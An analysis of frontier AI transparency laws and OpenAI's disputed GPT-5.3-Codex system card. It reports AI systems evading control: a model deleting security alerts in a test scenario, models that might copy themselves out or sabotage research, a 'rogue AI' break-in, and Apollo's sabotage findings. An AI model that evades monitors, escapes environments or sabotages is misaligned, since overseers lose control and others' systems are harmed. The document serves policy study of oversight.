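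Other employees have less protection when they report a danger, but an older California law already protects them when they report violations of the law. SB 53 made it illegal for developers to mislead the public in some ways or to fail to report an incident, so staff can now report these violations too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this wider range as the new law's major success. An employee who knows that a sentence in a system card is false may therefore be better protected than one who thinks the model is dangerous but cannot point to a broken rule.

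The committee's analysis notes that the drafters dropped contractors, who would be useful witnesses because they often carry out safety tests. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises such late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is too hard for an employee to prove. That objection is strongest for reports of danger. Someone reporting a misleading sentence still has to connect it to a catastrophic risk, but can show the Attorney General a test result alongside the published text.

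### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's law. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
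|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Misleading statements | Banned, with a good-faith exemption | Same | Same | Fines for misleading information given to the Commission on request |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
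| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Wilson Sonsini describes the shared ban on misleading statements and the 72-hour deadline, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois dates and penalties. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million in Europe but $1 million for a violation in California.

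Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law gives auditors a right of access and sets rules for keeping and publishing their results (summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). If auditors check a developer mainly against its own framework, they will find broken promises but not a dangerous ability that the developer never promised to test for.

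The EU's Code is stricter on this point because signatories must evaluate their models for each serious risk they identify. They must also tell the Commission's AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Few system cards describe such conditions. But developers send the full report to the AI Office and have to publish at most a summary, so the public may learn much less than the regulator.

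CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks, despite the US federal government's opposition to state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a good reason for lawmakers not to write the tests themselves, but a weaker reason not to require anyone outside the company to check the results.

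### Concealment, doubt and avoided knowledge

The good-faith exemption in the state laws should protect honest doubt. A developer that writes "we cannot rule out help to novices" after a trial with mixed results faces little legal risk. It would struggle to claim good faith for the same sentence if the trial had shown clear help.

A statement must be reasonable as well as made in good faith. This could matter when staff sincerely hold a motivated belief, because a court might find that no reasonable developer would have read the test result as they did. But a court might allow a lot of leeway where experts disagree about what the tests mean. It would probably be easier to convict a developer over a wrong date or an omitted result than over a judgement such as "very unlikely".

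A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't avoid it completely, because the law requires them to publish a framework and a summary of their risk assessments for each new frontier model, though a careful lawyer could satisfy the law with a short, vague summary. The objection is reasonable for interviews, blog posts and any detail beyond the minimum.

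The state laws deal less well with developers that avoid learning about risks. California requires a developer to send the state a summary of "any" assessment of the risks from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send. The developer must follow the testing plan in its framework, but it writes that plan itself, and a plan that requires less testing is harder to violate. The requirement that statements be reasonable may help in extreme cases, since a developer would struggle to defend declaring a model safe without testing it. But a developer that had done no testing could still truthfully write "we have not tested this."

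Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and for not requiring them to reduce a catastrophic risk they have found. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law produces only a disclosure of intentions. The lack of a duty to reduce known risks helps candour in one way, because a developer that finds a danger is less likely to face an expensive legal obligation as a result, although its own framework may still impose one.

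The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) views SB 53 more favourably, as a way to produce evidence for later laws by trusting companies to manage risks while the government checks what they say. Several of its contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports. The report also accepts that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It therefore disagrees with the critics on verification partly over timing. Carnegie treats the law as a first step, while Americans for Responsible Innovation was arguing against making it the national standard.

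### Enforcement so far

California said that the Hugging Face break-in, the first major incident after SB 53 took effect, did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, which is some evidence of candour, although Hugging Face might have traced the intrusion anyway.

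On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for possible serious incidents. A duty to monitor would make it harder for developers to avoid learning of a breakout. But OpenAI proposed counting only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. A model's escape from its test environment would not count if it didn't threaten anyone else's data, even though it would be an important warning.

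No penalty appears to have been imposed under SB 53 in its first eleven months, and the watchdog's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex has not led to a public ruling. Readers can infer little from this about whether developers have complied, because the attorney general may have found no violations, may still be investigating, or may lack the records needed to prove a violation. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers only since August.

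In September, California passed two laws on AI auditors, described in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, which an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "effectively super-auditors".

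The proposals in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, go further. The state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and widen incident reporting. Mandatory testing would directly address the problem of developers avoiding knowledge of their systems' dangers. But these are still recommendations, and developers in California can still choose which dangers to test for.

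## The tests applied to one disputed statement: GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California law, citing two paragraphs near the end of the system card. In them, OpenAI admitted that it could not properly measure one of the model's abilities, and said it had decided that its safety framework did not require it to act on that doubt. OpenAI has publicly explained its decision and several outsiders have disputed it, so the case is a good place to try the tests for honest uncertainty together.

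### Two admissions in one card

The first admission is at the front of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level but could not rule it out, because the model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three cyber tests. The model passed 12 of 15 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. It was only slightly better on CVE-Bench (90% against 87%) and no better at capture-the-flag puzzles.

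The second admission concerns internal deployment, meaning use of the model by OpenAI's own staff. The worry is that a model that was good at hacking and had its own goals might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. To do this, it would also need long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but also that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for it and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

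In a note that followed, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its framework was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that High cyber capability alone required safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

The reading mattered because OpenAI did not have those safeguards fully in place. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, where it must show that its protections are sufficient. OpenAI had apparently broken its own rule if High cyber capability alone triggered the requirement, but it could say that the rule did not yet apply if the model also had to be autonomous.

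### What the framework required

The main table in the April 2025 framework has one column for risks and another for safeguards. In the row for High cyber capability, OpenAI wrote, "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". The clause refers to an appendix, ends "for large-scale internal deployment", and does not mention autonomy.

The phrase "in conjunction with" is in the risk column beside it. The first risk is that attackers could automate and scale up their work. The second is that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model might bypass the sandboxing and monitoring that control it.

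This layout is OpenAI's best argument. The column heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the misalignment safeguard most naturally addresses the second risk, which exists only if the model is autonomous. Another table gives OpenAI some support. In its row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI proposed a misalignment report for any model rated High in any category. Unless autonomy was an unstated condition there, the proposal would have covered every model OpenAI treated as High in biology, which OpenAI probably did not intend.

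The critics can point to the appendix, which lists five claims OpenAI could make to show that a misaligned model would not do severe harm, including that the model lacks autonomy. The suggested proof is "Long-range Autonomy capability evaluations". If the safeguards applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI could never use this claim, because it would already have found the model to be autonomous. The claim makes sense only if the requirement applies before any finding of autonomy, and showing a lack of autonomy is one way to meet it. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, which weakens the argument a little, but the critics' reading still fits the text better.

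In practice, the two readings differ on who has to prove what. On the critics' reading, OpenAI needed evaluations showing that the model was not autonomous, and it had said it had no robust ones. On OpenAI's reading, it could wait for evidence that the model was autonomous.

### The complaint and the reply

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the Midas Project's complaint. The group argued that the High rating required misalignment safeguards, that OpenAI had released the model without them, and that SB 53 made the framework binding. It also argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group said that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder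 called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

Gallagher also criticizes the card itself. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for a High model, but readers had to reach page 29 to learn that one kind of safeguard might be missing.

Other readers also rejected OpenAI's explanation. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me" and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. According to Gallagher, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the wording clear. Mowshowitz did too, and he argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI would be in breach even on its own reading. OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity when it can't rule that level out, so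 Mowshowitz thinks it should also treat a model as autonomous until it can rule that out.

These readers knew about the dispute when they gave their opinions. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch summarised the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* when it came out, ten months before the dispute. He listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the things that High cyber capability triggers, but added "probably". His summary modestly supports both sides, because it shows an outsider leaning towards the critics' reading without being certain of it.

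OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The company based this on proxy evaluations, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed it. On this account, the people responsible for judging the model's autonomy relied on the best evidence available rather than an assumption, and the company openly explained in the card how it understood its own rule.

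### Does doubt lead to caution or away from it?

OpenAI handled its two doubts in opposite ways.

| | Cyber capability | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI admitted | It could not be certain that the model was High | It had no robust evaluations |
| Evidence it named | Three tests, each with a threshold | Proxies, with no threshold |
| How it treated the model | As if it had the ability | As if it did not |
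| Result | Extra safeguards against misuse | No further safeguards required for internal use |

OpenAI's doubt about cyber capability is easy to believe because the first decision created burdens that the company could have avoided. It had to monitor conversations, send some risky requests to a weaker model and ask some users to prove their identity. The monitor also raised many false alarms. On a deliberately hard set of examples, only 24% of the model responses it flagged should have been flagged. To avoid these burdens, OpenAI could have pointed to its own statement that passing the three tests was not sufficient for a High rating, and declared that the model fell short.

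There are reasons to discount this a little. A High rating also makes the product look capable, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it himself. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI was offering $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, which is generous but also brings in users. OpenAI had spent months building the safeguards, so most of their cost no longer depended on the rating.

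The second doubt saved OpenAI money and trouble. That alone does not make it dishonest, because nobody can guard against everything they are unsure of. Suppose p is the probability that the model has the ability, L is the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C is what they cost. They are worth having when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of safeguards, they are worthwhile whenever p is above 5%. An honest developer can decline them if it thinks p is lower, or if the safeguards are very expensive. But "we do not yet have evidence" leaves p anywhere from almost zero to quite high, so it can't justify the decision.

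When a developer admits that it does not know something, readers can check whether it then acted as if the danger were present or absent. Acting cautiously is fairly strong evidence that the doubt is honest, because caution places a burden on the developer. A less cautious response is weaker evidence either way, since an honest developer may have good reasons for it, but it becomes more suspicious when the same developer took the opposite approach to a similar question, as OpenAI did here within one card, and did not explain the difference.

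OpenAI could have explained the difference. It had firm test results on cyber capability but only weak signals on autonomy, and it wrote that its monitoring suggested the model had a low propensity for misalignment. It might reasonably have thought p much lower for autonomy. The test therefore moderately favours the view that convenience influenced the decision, but it does not show that OpenAI's staff believed the model was autonomous.

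### What the other tests add

OpenAI's admission about the Cyber Range was also more specific than its admission about autonomy. It described each Cyber Range scenario, named the three that the model failed and explained how the model solved some of the hardest. On autonomy, it named one proxy and gave neither a score nor a cut-off. The score appeared in its launch materials instead. Mowshowitz quotes it as 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, that was 12 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, a rival released at the same time. The model therefore led on the only proxy OpenAI had named, but readers could not tell what score would have worried the company. A model can do well on such tasks without being able to run an attack alone for days, so this is good evidence that OpenAI explained itself badly but only weak evidence that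 it was hiding something.

The gap looks worse because OpenAI's card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, included METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete. There is no comparable estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex. This measure is not the same as long-range autonomy, and METR may not have had time to test the newer model. But OpenAI knew that the measure existed and that outsiders would find it useful.

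OpenAI gave no likelihood for either cybersecurity or autonomy. This is weak evidence for either side, because hardly any developer gives one, but the omission matters more for autonomy. Once OpenAI had decided to treat the model as High in cybersecurity, readers did not need to know how likely it was to be High. For autonomy, a 2% chance and a 30% chance would have called for different decisions.

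The trail of evidence on autonomy runs in both directions. OpenAI's conclusion gets its best support from Irregular, which tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes. The model solved none of them. Irregular also found that it often gave up or asked for hints on other challenges, contrary to instructions. And the Cyber Range results are less impressive than they look, because the model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario. If it succeeded 10% of the time, it would still pass about 81% of scenarios:

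1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

But in the same card OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". In one scenario, the model set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts. This is the kind of skill that the framework's second risk describes, although it was not misalignment, because OpenAI had told the model to carry out an attack.

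The two statements about autonomy can both be true. The framework defines long-range autonomy as enough to carry out a severe attack without human direction, including by deceiving people where necessary, and a model can improve a good deal without reaching that level. But OpenAI does not explain in the card how far below that level it thought the model was. This omission is fairly strong evidence that the conclusion was under-supported.

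The timing of OpenAI's clarification looks bad, but an honest company and a strategic one could both have noticed the problem that week. OpenAI published the clarification on the day the clause first became inconvenient, when SB 53 had been in force for five weeks. No earlier model had been High in cybersecurity, so the clause had never mattered before, and people often find a flaw in a rule only when they have to apply it.

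OpenAI's conduct in the months before the release is more telling. It had committed in the framework to developing better measurements of long-range autonomy, and then had almost ten months to build the test. In November 2025, it wrote in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* card that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future", which left nearly three months to check what the High rating would require. The delay is moderate evidence that OpenAI either avoided finding out or planned poorly, and outsiders can't easily tell which. In OpenAI's favour, it announced its new reading of the framework, whereas Zhu found that developers often weaken their frameworks without saying so.

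Outside testers examined the model, but none of them checked the disputed judgement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after "tens of hours of analysis", though the center's own experts were also involved in the testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that covert action was rare but that the model was better at sabotage than any other model it had tested. Apollo said this "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of those arguments. Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit sabotage, so its results are weak evidence of whether the model could do so alone over several days. OpenAI published these findings even though they weakened its case, which counts against the idea that it was trying to hide the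 danger.

### What happened next

OpenAI had promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the framework that California law requires. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. A dispute like February's would now have to start with the wording of the new document. Anthropic had separated its legal and voluntary commitments in much the same way.

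OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the clearest later account of how the company measures long-running behaviour. Staff using a model trained for long tasks saw failures that had not appeared in pre-deployment tests. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring access. The episode involved a different model, so it cannot show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, but it makes OpenAI's February admission more believable, since the company's tests were still missing important behaviour five months later. It also shows why internal use needed safeguards while the tests were poor.

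After the Hugging Face break-in that month, the Midas Project's founder told Nolan that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI answered in its August notice, which said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a later model. This time, its uncertainty led to caution inside the company as well as outside it. OpenAI monitored every agentic use of the model, including in training and testing, and the monitors could trigger a response that interrupted dangerous activity.

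*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The monitoring needed for GPT-5.3-Codex might have cost less, but the figure suggests OpenAI had a real financial reason to prefer the lenient reading in February.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. In late September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing such runs, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this. By November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described internal deployment as a stage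 of its own, with alignment tests and close monitoring. These changes bring its practice nearer to what the critics had wanted, but they came after a serious incident and do not amount to an admission that the February reading was wrong.

Officials have not publicly resolved the complaint. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about a different issue, its failure to confirm that the test environment in the July incident was secure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

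Even a ruling against OpenAI might not change its behaviour much. Mowshowitz thinks that avoiding a fine in the low millions would not justify delaying the model by a day. He also accepts that punishing OpenAI would penalise it for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. The Midas Project built much of its case on OpenAI's own admissions, and a company with a vaguer system card would have been harder to accuse.

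### What a careful reader can infer

OpenAI probably did not know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It had no good test, outside results conflicted, and its later experience with long-running models confirms that the tests were weak. OpenAI's admission that it did not know looks honest. But it could have avoided some of this ignorance, because it had seen the need for better tests well before it released the model.

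The decision that followed is harder to defend. OpenAI resolved one doubt cautiously and the other to suit itself, relied on the weaker reading of its framework, and did not say what result would have changed its mind. This pattern fits motivated belief better than strategic vagueness, because OpenAI disclosed both the missing tests and the disputed reading, and no published evidence shows that its staff had a firmer answer about autonomy than they gave.

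Drafts of the framework from April 2025 could show whether OpenAI meant autonomy to be a condition. The Safety Advisory Group's records could show whether its members judged the model's autonomy before or after somebody noticed the problem with the clause, and what score on the proxies would have worried them. California's attorney general could seek both the drafts and the records in an investigation. OpenAI could also run GPT-5.3-Codex through the evaluations it built in July and publish the results. That would help settle whether the model was autonomous, but not what the company believed when it released the model.
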